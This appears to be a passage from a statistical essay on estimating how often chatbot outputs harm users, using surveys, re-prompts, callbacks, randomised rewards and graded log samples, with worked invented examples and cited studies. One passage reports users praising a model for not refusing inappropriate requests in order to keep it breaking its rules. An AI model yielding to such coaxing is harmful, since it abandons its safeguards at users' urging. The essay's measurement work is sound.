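Two reports a day about the wrong dose could come from four affected users a day if half of them report it, or from 200 if 1% do. The reports reveal the failure equally fast in both cases, but the second does fifty times as much harm. To tell the cases apart, the provider needs exposure data, a count of the users who received the wrong dose. It can get this count by searching its logs once it knows about the failure, but an outside body would have to ask the provider for it.

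Nobody can search for a failure they don't know about, and unseen failures may have gone unreported because they are rarer than known ones, so an estimate shouldn't assume that the two are equally common. Suppose the 300 known outputs appeared in 15,000 of a million conversations, or 50 each, with no conversation containing more than one. If the 600 unseen outputs also appeared in 50 conversations each, the harm rate would be 4.5%. If they appeared in five each, they would add 3,000 conversations, and the harm rate would be 1.8%.

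## Using re-prompts to learn about users who did not report

When users ignore both the survey and the "report" button, the provider's logs still record what they did next. They may ask for a real citation after receiving an invented one, or rephrase a question or regenerate the output after a muddled answer. A *re-prompt* is any such attempt to get a better output. Providers already have enormous numbers of re-prompts, so they could try using them in place of callbacks.

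### Why a re-prompt is not a callback

The provider calls people back whether or not they were harmed, gives them another chance to say whether harm occurred, and records the attempt for everyone. Re-prompts are like callbacks only in that the provider records them for everyone.

Users decide for themselves whether to re-prompt, often because of the output. Unlike someone who doesn't respond to a callback survey, a user who doesn't re-prompt was never asked a question. A re-prompt also doesn't establish whether the output was harmful. "Make it shorter" gives no indication either way, and a user who moves on to another subject may be satisfied or may have given up.

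Suppose that half of the 500 harmed users in the invented survey re-prompted, and so did 10% of the 9,500 unharmed users. Then 250 harmed users and 950 unharmed users re-prompted, for a total of 1,200. If the provider counted each of them as reporting harm, it would estimate that 12% of users were harmed. Most of the users it counted would be unharmed, and it would miss half of the harmed ones.

Re-prompts could still be useful as indirect evidence, depending on how closely they are related to harm.

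### What follow-up messages contain

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in two public collections of chatbot conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare models, so its users are often testing them. Besides praise, the researchers distinguished four kinds of negative feedback:

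- rephrasing the request;
- saying that the answer was wrong;
- saying that it was wrong and how to correct it;
- asking for something the answer left out.

They labelled every follow-up message in 34 WildChat conversations by hand, and 30 of the 34 users gave feedback in their second message. Praise was rare. But *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-ups from the same collection, and it labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The gap probably comes mostly from how the studies define feedback. The first counts a request for a missing detail as negative feedback, whereas the second counts only explicit feedback. A re-prompt rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the provider defines what it counts.

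Automatic detection was poor in the earlier study. The researchers prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to find the feedback in the fully labelled conversations. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. Flagging messages at random would have been right at least as often, because most of the labelled follow-ups contained feedback. Peng and colleagues used a larger model. They checked 200 of its labels by hand, and most of the positive and negative ones were correct.

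#### Reading dissatisfaction from the text

Even a perfect reading of a transcript might not reveal how the user felt. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, a 2025 study of programming conversations, used a language model to score users' satisfaction, and the scores matched manual reviews in over 87% of cases. However, the reviewers also inferred satisfaction from the transcripts, partly from words such as "don't" and "no", so the agreement doesn't show that the model or the reviewers were right.

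Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) had a better standard in *Beyond Fluent Responses* because ChatGPT users had marked the responses they found dissatisfying. The researchers tried to identify those responses from the user's next message in 107 conversations. They scored each method by its precision, averaged over stricter and looser settings. The best methods scored about 33%, compared with 17.8% for guessing. In one error, a user pasted a line of code unrelated to the previous answer, and the model classified this as a sign of dissatisfaction.

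*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how re-prompting relates to failure. Twenty-six students submitted ChatGPT conversations with a note on what they had wanted and how it went. Of the 194 usable conversations, 61.5% had at least one follow-up. Users reported failure in 30% of conversations with a follow-up and 12% of those without. About 80% of failed conversations had a follow-up, but so did 56% of successful ones.

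The students chose which conversations to submit, so these are not general rates. Their notes also describe failures that would not appear in a log. One student sent 16 follow-ups and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but noted that about 10% of the content was inaccurate. Another gave up on a coding problem because "it was too much work to continue troubleshooting", which would look the same in a log as stopping because they were satisfied.

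### Dissatisfaction is not harm

These studies measure whether users got what they wanted, which is sometimes a harmful output. A user who is pleased by a harmful answer, as many of Claude's users were, has no reason to re-prompt. If the system refuses to give instructions for something dangerous, the user may rephrase the request five times, although no harmful output has occurred.

Liu, Zhang and Choi found a pattern like this in both collections. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and on inspection, they found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. Some users in LMSYS praised a model to encourage it to keep breaking its rules. Refusals were not a major source of complaints, though. They made up less than 3% of responses and were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere.

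Even a small number of complaints about correct refusals can make a model trained on user feedback less accurate. Peng and colleagues used follow-up messages to train models that score responses. Their data contained 572 complaints about correct refusals, out of about 186,000 examples. Leaving those complaints uncorrected cut the smaller model's accuracy at recognising a proper refusal from 90.4% to 28.5%.

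Much of the remaining feedback is a matter of taste. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a language model classified only 47.9% of negative feedback as applying to everyone who asked the same question. The rest depended on the user, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The researchers were partly replying to Liu, Zhang and Choi, who had got mixed results from training models on feedback. They found that feedback does help a model repair an answer. A large model resolved 89% of the problems users had raised when it was given their feedback, compared with 70% without it. Re-prompts are therefore useful for improving a product, but one like the request for a vegan recipe is not evidence of harm.

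### Re-prompts as a shadow variable

Survey statisticians have a use for imperfect signals of this kind. A *shadow variable* is something the provider knows about everyone that is related to harm but, once harm is known, has no further relation to whether the person answers. With Z = 1 for users who re-prompted and Z = 0 for the others, the second condition is

P(R = 1 | Y, Z, X) = P(R = 1 | Y, X).

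*On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2015) gives the example of a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Some teachers did not return their assessments, perhaps because of what they would have said, but the researchers had a report from every child's parents. The parents' view was probably related to the teacher's, and it had no obvious way to affect whether the teacher replied except through the teacher's opinion of the child.

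In *A new instrumental method for dealing with endogenous selection*, D'Haultfoeuille (2010) developed the general theory and called the variable an instrument. That name can mislead, because a response instrument, such as a randomly assigned reward for answering, works the opposite way, in that it changes who answers but is unrelated to harm.

#### Solving for the harmed users who did not answer

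The invented provider now needs only the first round of its yes-or-no survey, along with its logs.

| | Re-prompted | Did not re-prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered yes | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Answered no | 190 | 1,710 | 1,900 |
| Did not answer | 860 | 6,940 | 7,800 |

Half of the harmed respondents re-prompted, and so did 10% of the unharmed ones. If re-prompting is a valid shadow variable, the same percentages hold among people who did not answer. Let h be the number of harmed people among them and u the number of unharmed people. Then

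h + u = 7,800

0.5h + 0.1u = 860.

If all 7,800 had been unharmed, 780 of them would have re-prompted. The actual number is 80 higher, and each harmed person adds 0.4 re-prompts on average, so h = 80/0.4 = 200. Adding the 300 who said yes gives 500 harmed users and a harm rate of 5%, which is correct.

One round is enough here because the logs add information about the people who never answered. Two rounds of callbacks gave four numbers for five unknowns. This table has six numbers, but only five are independent because the total is fixed at 10,000. There are also five unknowns: the harm rate, the re-prompt rates of harmed and unharmed users, and the response rates of both groups. Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015) count them the same way in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random* and credit an earlier paper with proving that the solution is unique.

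There is no second round, so the provider doesn't have to assume that resistance is stable. Re-prompting also doesn't have to be an accurate sign of harm. If the provider's software missed 64% of re-prompts at random, it would record re-prompts for 18% of harmed users and 3.6% of unharmed users, and the two equations would still give 5% on average.

#### The margin of error

Noise makes the estimate less precise. With perfect detection, the standard error in the invented survey is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for two rounds of callbacks. If the software misses 64% of re-prompts, the standard error rises to 2.6 points.

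Real re-prompts may be a weaker signal of harm than those in the invented example. In the student pilot, 80% of failed conversations and 56% of successful ones included a re-prompt. If harmed and unharmed users re-prompted at those rates, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points, nearly as large as the harm rate itself. The provider would do better with a narrower signal, such as users saying the answer was wrong, if unharmed users rarely do so.

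### When frustration affects both re-prompting and answering

The calculation works only if harmed users who re-prompt are exactly as likely to answer the survey as harmed users who don't. There are good reasons to doubt this. A user who has asked three times for a real citation is annoyed, and that may make them more likely to answer the survey so they can report what went wrong. It may also make them less likely to answer, if they are too fed up to help the provider.

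The table shows what happens when harmed users who re-prompt answer at a different rate from those who don't, while 60% of harmed users still answer overall. In every row, half of the harmed users re-prompt, and unharmed users behave as they did above.

| Harmed re-prompters who answer | Other harmed users who answer | Re-prompts among harmed respondents | Re-prompts among people who did not answer | Estimated harm rate |
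|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 200 of 300 | 810 | 3.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 150 of 300 | 860 | 5.0% |
| 40% | 80% | 100 of 300 | 910 | 8.6% |

In the first row, re-prompters are over-represented among the harmed people who answered, so the provider thinks that two thirds of harmed users re-prompt. It applies the same rate to the people who did not answer, finds few re-prompts among them, and concludes that only 53 of them were harmed instead of 200.

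Factors other than frustration could also link re-prompting to answering the survey. Obvious errors may lead users to do both, while subtler harms may lead them to do neither. People who spend longer in the app have more time to re-prompt and more chances to see the survey. The topic can matter too. In the student pilot, 80% of coding conversations had a follow-up, compared with 31% of brainstorming ones, so a provider should at least do the calculation separately for each topic.

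*A cautionary tale on instrumental calibration* (Lesage, Haziza and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) describes a similar problem in household surveys. Richer people have larger homes, but home size is a flawed shadow variable for income because people who live far from work also tend to have larger homes, and they are out more when interviewers call. The paper shows that the resulting bias grows as the link between the shadow variable and the outcome weakens. Re-prompts are a weak sign of harm, so even a slight violation of the shadow-variable assumption could matter.

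Unharmed users make the problem worse because there are so many of them. Suppose harmed users satisfy the assumption, but 22% of unharmed re-prompters answer the survey, compared with just under 20% of other unharmed users. The equations then give an estimate of −44 harmed people among those who did not answer and a harm rate of 2.6%, even though 3% of users have already said yes.

#### Testing the assumption

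D'Haultfoeuille points out that data can refute the shadow variable assumption, which is not true of missing at random. In the invented survey, the re-prompt rate among people who did not answer has to lie between the 10% of unharmed respondents and the 50% of harmed ones. A rate outside that range gives an impossible answer, which means something is wrong. But passing this test proves little. The row that gave 3.5% passed, with a rate of 10.4%. Recording the number of re-prompts as none, one or several would supply an extra equation and therefore a stricter test.

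*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, a 2025 paper on a related problem, acknowledges that suitable shadow variables are hard to find and advises checking how much the results depend on the variable chosen. The hypothetical provider could recalculate the harm rate assuming that unharmed people who did not answer re-prompted slightly more or less often than the 10% seen among unharmed respondents. At 11% the harm rate would be about 3%, and at 9% about 7%.

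*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) turns this kind of check into a formal method for AI-generated shadow variables. The analyst sets a limit on how much the variable may directly affect response, and the method returns a range of estimates that widens as the limit rises. Combining several valid shadow variables never widens the range compared with using one alone.

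A provider that knows the direction of the bias can also bound the harm rate. D'Haultfoeuille shows how to do this when the chance of answering only ever rises, or only ever falls, with the outcome and with the shadow variable. Suppose the provider is confident that harm makes people more likely to answer, and that re-prompters are at least as likely to answer as others. Then the shadow variable estimate is, if anything, too low. An ordinary adjustment that weights re-prompters and others back to their true numbers is too high, because it ignores the remaining effect of harm. With the counts in the first row, these two estimates put the harm rate between 3.5% and 11%, a wide range that contains the true rate.

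### Why harm-only reports still give no answer

D'Haultfoeuille's shadow-variable method, like the callback method, needs some unharmed users to respond, so it cannot estimate a rate of harm from clicks on a "report" button.

Suppose a provider with 10,000 users has 300 harm-only reports, half of them from users who re-prompted. Another 1,050 users re-prompted but did not report. The provider can estimate from the reports that 50% of harmed users re-prompt, but it can't estimate how often unharmed users do, because it collects no reports from them. If unharmed users never re-prompt, the 1,050 re-prompts must come from 2,100 harmed users who did not report, and the harm rate is 24%. If 10% of unharmed users re-prompt, the harm rate is 5%. If 10.8% do, every harmed user has already reported and the harm rate is 3%.

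If re-prompting is a valid shadow variable, the provider can use the logs to narrow the possible range from 3–100% to 3–24%. To get a single figure, the provider would need to find out how often unharmed users re-prompt, for example by having people judge a random sample of conversations.

### Better uses for re-prompts

When re-prompting directly affects response, it should be treated as one of the known characteristics X instead of as a shadow variable. Lesage and colleagues note that the most useful variables for ordinary adjustments are related to both the outcome and response, which disqualifies them as shadow variables. In the row that gave 3.5%, however, adjusting for re-prompting alone lowers the share of yeses only from 13.6% to 11%.

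Combining re-prompts with callbacks works much better. Suppose the provider contacts everyone in that example a second time. Harm multiplies the odds of answering by 16 among users who re-prompted and by about 2.7 among the others. These ratios stay the same in the second round, but everyone's odds of answering fall by a factor of 2.25. About 66 more harmed users and 760 more unharmed users answer. If the provider ignores re-prompting, the callback formula gives a harm rate of 4.3%, because the most responsive harmed users are mostly absent from the second round. Calculating separately for each group gives the correct 5%. The provider has to judge whether the effect of harm on answering is stable within each group, but not why re-prompters behave differently.

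Treating re-prompting as a known characteristic is also safer in surveys about several harms. Miao and colleagues observe that a survey with many questions may need a different shadow variable for each one. Re-prompts might be a reasonable signal of invented citations but a useless one for flattery. As a known characteristic, re-prompting does little damage if it is unrelated to one of the questions.

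Re-prompts can also help a provider choose which conversations to ask about. In the invented survey, 250 of the 1,200 conversations with a re-prompt were harmful, or 21%, compared with 2.8% of the others. A thousand requests about re-prompted conversations would reach about 208 harmed users, whereas a thousand random requests would reach about 50. The provider still has to contact some of the other users, because half of the harmful conversations in the survey had no re-prompt. For harms that users enjoy, that share could be nearly 100%.

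## Checking the estimate

The 5% estimate in the main example depends on an assumption that an analyst cannot confirm from the survey's counts alone. Before publishing such an estimate, the analyst should find out how much it would change if the assumption were wrong, and whether other evidence supports the assumption.

### Worst-case bounds

The simplest check is to assume nothing about the people who never answered. In the main example, that leaves a range from 380 to 7,340 harmed users, or 3.8% to 73.4%.

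Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply the same reasoning to election polls. In general,

lowest rate = share of respondents who say yes × response rate

highest rate = lowest rate + share who never answer.

The gap between the two figures always equals the share of people who never answer, here 69.6 percentage points. A bigger survey with the same response rate would not narrow it.

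Dominitz and Manski want pollsters to include this uncertainty in the margin of error. In one of their examples, a New York Times/Siena College poll from summer 2024, about 1.4% of the voters called took part. The published margin of error was 2.8 points. Their formula, which allows for any possible views among the people who did not respond, gives about 49 points.

Bounds this wide rarely help anyone make a decision, but they show a reviewer how much of the estimate comes from the answers and how much from the assumption. Knowing only whether harm made people less likely to answer the second request can narrow them considerably. If the provider is confident that it did not, the harm rate among people who never answered can be at most the 9.5% seen in round two. The overall rate must then be between 3.8% and 10.4%, which rules out most of the original range. If harm did discourage people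 from answering the second request, the overall rate must be between 10.4% and 73.4%, which rules out very little.

### What the answers can rule out

Miao and colleagues point out that their model restricts the data by requiring a(y)/b(y), the first-round answers divided by the second-round answers, to be greater than d in both groups, as in the derivation.

A single yes-or-no survey almost always satisfies the inequality. The check is more useful when the provider fits one model to many topics, because each topic's d then depends partly on data from the other topics. Suppose the model gives d = 2.25 for conversations about relationships, but 120 harmed users answered in round one and 60 in round two. The ratio of these counts is 2, which implies first-round odds of −0.25, which is impossible. Either the counts are unusual by chance or the model's assumption that relationships are like other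 topics is wrong.

A third round of contact allows a stronger check. If the response odds ratio is the same in all three rounds, the provider has six numbers and five unknowns, so the numbers can be inconsistent with the assumption. Li and colleagues suggest comparing the estimates from different pairs of rounds.

However, estimates from different pairs of rounds can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the true harm rate is 5% and the response odds ratio halves each round, from 6 to 3 to 1.5, while unharmed users' odds of answering fall by a factor of 2.25 each round. The first two rounds give an estimate of 3.8% and the last two give 3.7%, which are close because both estimates have the same source of error.

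#### Testing whether answers are missing at random

Miao and colleagues point out that the callback model's test of whether answers are missing at random stays valid even if the stableness of resistance assumption fails, because the response odds ratio is 1 in both rounds whenever answers are missing at random.

If the survey asks a yes-or-no question and nothing else is known about users, the test simply compares the share of yes answers in the two rounds. In the invented survey, these shares are 13.6% and 9.5%. If harm had no effect on who answered, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance in about one in 500 surveys.

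A provider should test for a difference between first and second answers within each topic. In the earlier example where answers were missing at random once the provider knew the topic, 40% of health users and 10% of others answered the first request. If the same percentages of the remaining users answered a second request, the overall share of yeses would fall from 8.75% among the first answers to 7.5% among the second, only because more of the first answers were about health.

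A significant result does not show that the 5% is right. A nonsignificant result is even harder to interpret, because the test can miss real bias. Suppose 60% of harmed users answer each request they receive, while the share of unharmed users who answer falls from 20% to 10%. The second round brings in 120 yeses and 760 noes, so the share of yeses is 13.6% in both rounds. The test finds no difference, and the callback formula gives a harm rate of 13.6% instead of 5%.

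Li and colleagues' turnout study found clear evidence of response bias by turnout but not by vote choice. They estimated that voters' odds of answering were about 5 times those of non-voters, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 15, which is clear evidence against missing at random. For Trump voters compared with people who voted for someone else, the estimated odds ratio was 0.67, with an interval from 0.36 to 1.23. Because that interval includes 1, the test showed no clear bias, even though respondents understated Trump's share of the vote by five points.

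### If the response odds ratio changes

In the main example, the ratio is 6 in both rounds. The next check is to change it in round two while keeping the true harm rate at 5% throughout. The table shows what the provider would then estimate.

| True ratio in round two | Harmed users who answer in round two | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 3.8% |
| 6 | 80 | 5.0% |
| 12 | 114 | 10.6% |

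Li and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Their estimates were too low when the ratio fell and too high when it rose. The errors were small for changes of up to about 20% and grew with larger changes.

An analyst faces this problem the other way round, knowing that 80 harmed users answered in round two but not what the true rate is. The solution is to keep the counts fixed, assume that the second-round ratio is k times the first-round ratio, and solve for the harm rate. If m is the number of harmed users who did not answer in round one, the invented counts give

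k = (2/3) × m(7,040 − m) / ((m − 80)(7,800 − m)).

With k = 1, the solution is m = 200, which gives the usual 500 harmed users. Other values of k give other rates.

| Second-round ratio ÷ first-round ratio (k) | Implied ratios in rounds one and two | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09 and 0.05 | 52% |
| 0.67 | 1.5 and 1 | 10.4% |
| 0.8 | 3.7 and 3.0 | 6.2% |
| 1 | 6 and 6 | 5.0% |
| 1.25 | 7.8 and 9.8 | 4.5% |
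| 2 | 10.6 and 21 | 4.1% |

A fall in the ratio between rounds would distort the estimate much more than a rise. If the ratio doubled, the true rate is slightly below 5%, but if it halved, the true rate is 52%. The implied ratios help readers judge whether 52% is believable, since it would require harm to make people far less likely to answer. The 10.4% row matches the continuum of resistance.

The provider needs to choose a range for k before it sees the results, and past surveys offer some guidance. In the turnout study, the ratio fell from about 6.6 to 6.1, so k was about 0.92. That value would give a true harm rate of 5.3% in the invented survey. The Norwegian health survey suggests that larger changes also happen. Li and colleagues allowed k to vary from 0.61 to 1.65 in their sensitivity analysis. That range would give harm rates from 4.3% to 22% in the invented survey.

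A provider that considers values of the ratio k from 0.8 to 1.25 reasonable could report a harm rate of 5%, with a range of 4.5% to 6.2%. It also has to add sampling error, which is larger where the estimated rate is higher. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points at k = 0.8, compared with 0.6 at k = 1. Extending each end of the range by two standard errors gives roughly 3.8% to 9%.

It can also report how large a change in the ratio would alter a decision. For example, if the provider would withdraw the model at a harm rate of 10%, the ratio would have to have fallen by about a third for the true rate to be that high when the estimate is 5%.

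### Correcting mistaken answers

As in the turnout study, even a perfect correction for nonresponse would estimate only what users would say if they all answered, and some of those answers would be mistaken.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. The standard correction, published by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen in 1978, uses two measures of accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly harmed users who say yes, and *specificity* is the share of unharmed users who say no. Then

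true harm rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose that 70% of harmed users would say yes and 98% of unharmed users would say no. If the callback estimate is 5%, the true harm rate is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03/0.68, or 4.4%. The harmed users who say no and the unharmed users who say yes nearly cancel out in this example, but they may not at other levels of accuracy.

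| Sensitivity | Specificity | True harm rate if 5% would say yes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5.0% |
| 70% | 98% | 4.4% |
| 70% | 95% | 0% |
| 50% | 99% | 8.2% |
| 20% | 99% | 21% |

Every row is consistent with the same survey, and more callbacks would not help to choose between the rows. The provider needs outside judges to measure sensitivity and specificity.

#### Which conversations to judge

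Judging only the conversations of people who answered can badly distort the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. In the example with 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity, people who would say yes have a 76% chance of answering at least one request, compared with 28% for people who would say no. Yeses, correct or not, are therefore over-represented among the answers. Judges who looked only at respondents would find a sensitivity of about 86% and a specificity of about 94.7%. Using those figures in the formula gives a harm rate below zero.

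The provider can fix this by weighting each judged answer by the inverse of its chance of being received, as it does when it estimates the harm rate. This works if, among people who would give the same answer, those who are right and those who are wrong are equally likely to respond.

Judging also adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a margin of error that includes the uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity. The method was developed for language models that grade other models' answers, but the same reasoning applies to users. Suppose the judges examine 50 harmful and 500 harmless conversations, chosen without regard to who responded. The standard error of the 4.4% is then about 1.3 percentage points, more than twice that of the uncorrected estimate. Most of the increase comes from specificity, because nearly all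 users are unharmed and a small error in their rate of false yeses affects thousands of people. The judges should therefore spend much of their time on harmless conversations.

The correction can also mislead a provider that compares two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the same accuracy figures for both. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so when that number is small, a slight mismatch in the figures produces a large error. Suppose a new chatbot has a true harm rate of 8% but sounds more convincing, so only 35% of its harmed users notice. About 4.6% of users would say yes. If the provider uses the old chatbot's figure of 70%, it will estimate a harm rate of 3.9% and conclude that the new chatbot is safer than the old one, at 4.4%.

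### Randomising the request

A provider can also estimate the harm rate without comparing early and late answers. It sends some users, chosen at random, a request they are more likely to answer, such as one that offers a small reward. Because the offer is random, the two groups should have the same harm rate, which makes the offer a response instrument.

Suppose the invented provider sends 5,000 users a plain request and offers another 5,000 a reward. Each group contains 250 harmed users.

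| | Harmed users who answer | Unharmed users who answer | Share of answers that are yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 150 of 250 | 950 of 4,750 | 13.6% |
| Request with reward | 200 of 250 | 1,900 of 4,750 | 9.5% |

The share of yes answers falls when more people answer, which suggests that harmed users are over-represented among those who answer in the plain group. But randomisation alone does not give the harm rate, because the provider has only four numbers for five unknowns: the harm rate, and the response rates of harmed and unharmed users in each group. Sun, Miao and Wickramarachchi make essentially the same count in *On Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonignorable Missing Data Using Instrumental Variables* and conclude that the method needs a further assumption.

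A common choice is that harm multiplies the odds of answering by the same amount with and without the reward. This resembles stableness of resistance, but it compares two groups at the same time instead of one group at two times. If h is the number of harmed users in each group, then

[150/(h − 150)] / [950/(4,050 − h)] = [200/(h − 200)] / [1,900/(3,100 − h)].

The solutions are 250 and 6,000. Only the first is possible in a group of 5,000, so the harm rate is 250/5,000, or 5%. The standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, slightly larger than with callbacks, but the provider needs only one round.

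Fading annoyance and late discovery cannot bias this comparison the way they bias callbacks, as long as both groups get their requests at the same time. The assumption can fail for other reasons. If the reward is credit for using the chatbot, people who have decided to leave because of a bad experience will care less about it. If the reward raises harmed users' response rate to 70% instead of 80%, the estimate falls to 3.9%. A cash payment or a prompt that stays on the screen longer would be safer than product credit. Either would also be safer than an apology, which might appeal mainly to people with a complaint.

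#### A survey that discouraged people from answering

*Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) tried the approach on a US survey from March 2019. The polling company Ipsos drew 3,573 people from its online panel and randomly divided them into two groups. It asked the 1,805 in the control group about politics in the usual way, and 61% answered the question about voting. The other 1,768 could choose to discuss politics, sports, films or health. Bailey counted people in this group as respondents only if they chose politics and answered the question, which reduced the response rate to 22%.

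Of all respondents, 77% said they were "absolutely certain" to vote in the next November election. Ordinary weighting by characteristics such as age and education lowered this to 75%, and Bailey's method lowered it to about 57%. He notes that this is closer to typical midterm turnout, but turnout doesn't measure how many people are certain they will vote, so there is no true figure to compare the estimate with.

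The correction may be too large. People who like politics are more likely both to vote and to choose politics from a list of topics, so voting may have affected response more strongly in the group that had a choice. Bailey's method assumes that the effect was the same in both groups, and he acknowledges that if this is wrong, the result could look like nonignorable nonresponse. A chatbot provider would face the same problem if it let some users choose whether to give feedback about speed, design or harmful answers. Harmed users would be drawn to the last option, so the provider could not assume that harm affected response equally in both groups.

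In the same survey, bias in approval of Donald Trump appeared only within particular groups. Among white people in the Midwest, Bailey's estimate of approval was 58%, compared with 43% after ordinary weighting. A provider that tests only its overall harm rate could miss similar differences between topics or countries.

Rare answers are a problem here too. Only 7% of the white Democrats who responded approved of Trump, and Bailey says the method had little statistical power for this group.

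#### When the reward makes too little difference

The offer must change the response rate substantially, or the two groups will be too similar to compare. The turnout survey randomised an advance postcard, the length of the title, the order of the questions and whether people could see a cash incentive through the envelope. Together these had no clear effect on response (p = 0.42), so Li and colleagues could not use them as instruments. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a survey of researchers, randomised incentives and reminders. Both significantly affected who completed the survey, and the analysis used them to correct for nonresponse.

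A chatbot provider could combine the two methods by randomising a reward in the first round and then contacting everyone who did not answer. If the reward and the callbacks give similar harm rates, that agreement is better evidence than agreement between two callback estimates, because different mistakes would bias each method. Li and colleagues recommend using both where possible.

### Grading the logs instead

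One objection to relying on user reports is that a provider could instead have people read a random sample of its conversation logs and count the harmful conversations.

For many harms, a *graded sample* would be the better choice. If the graders made no mistakes, a sample of roughly 1,300 to 1,500 conversations would be as precise as the callback survey of 10,000 users. Reading 1,450 conversations at five minutes each would take about 120 hours. The graders would also catch pleasant falsehoods that users never notice, and nobody would have to assume anything about who responds.

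Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar proposal in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. They argued that AI companies should publish how often each kind of harmful output occurs, as social media companies do for harmful posts. They pointed out that a company needs to analyse only a small sample to calculate these rates. They also expected AI to do much of the sorting, with people making the final judgments. A model can find conversations about medicine, for example, but an expert has to decide whether the advice was wrong.

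#### Graders make mistakes too

Using a language model for the final judgment would save a lot of reading, but even a low error rate can distort the estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. In a check against known answers, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 87%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 97%). The study then applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to its estimates, setting the result to zero whenever the model labelled fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, since false positives alone could explain a share that low.

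Peer review is a different subject, but if a model judged harmful conversations with the same accuracy, it would flag 7.4% of conversations at a true harm rate of 5%, and about 41% of the flagged conversations would be harmless. At a true rate of 0.5%, it would flag 3.6%, and 88% of those would be harmless.

The correction removes this bias only if the provider knows the error rates precisely. Three mistakes in 94 are consistent with a false positive rate anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. Even if the model graded every conversation the provider ever had, the corrected estimate of 5% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, more than three times that of the callback survey. To match the callback survey's precision, people would have to check the model's judgment on about 1,500 harmless conversations, and with the same effort they could grade a random sample themselves.

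Using the model as a filter is more efficient. Of 10,000 conversations, it would flag about 740. If people read all of those and a random 700 of the rest, they would read about as many conversations as before, but the standard error would fall from 0.6 to about 0.4 percentage points. The random sample is essential because it is used to estimate how many harmful conversations the model missed.

Human graders also disagree with each other and lack information. A grader may not know whether a user's account of a quarrel is true, or whether medical advice is unsuitable because of a condition the user never mentioned. Lee and colleagues treat human judgment as the truth and leave disagreement between people for future work. A provider should at least have two people grade some of the same conversations, so readers can see how often the graders disagree.

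#### What the logs leave out

Outsiders usually cannot take a graded sample because they do not have the logs. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where much of the harmful content is public, so researchers can see it. A regulator without the logs can still contact a random sample of the public twice, or randomise a payment for answering. Users can also choose to share conversations with an outside body for grading, though people who agree to share may differ from those who refuse.

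Logs also end when the conversation does. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone who asks a chatbot about their state's divorce laws without knowing that the answer may be unreliable. A grader can see that the answer was wrong but not whether the user relied on it, checked it with a lawyer or forgot about it. The disempowerment study likewise missed users who regretted sending a message but never returned to tell Claude. Only the user, or someone close to them, can report what happened after the conversation.

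The two methods therefore suit different definitions of harm. A provider should grade its logs to learn how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice, but it has to ask people to learn how often they suffer because of that advice.

#### Grading conversations from people who never answered

A provider with access to logs can also check the callback estimate directly by grading conversations. In the main example, the callback method implies that 1.7% of the people who never answered were harmed, while the continuum of resistance implies 9.5%. Graders who read 1,000 of these people's conversations should find about 17 harmful ones if the callback method is right and about 95 if the continuum of resistance is right.

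Graders and users will sometimes disagree about what is harmful, so the provider should also grade conversations from people who said yes and people who said no. Suppose graders find harm in 80% of the yes conversations and 1% of the no conversations. If the callback method is right, they should find about 23 harmful conversations among the 1,000. If they find 80, the response odds ratio probably changed between rounds, or silent users were less likely to notice harm. In that case, the provider should rely on the graded sample for any harm that graders can see in a transcript.
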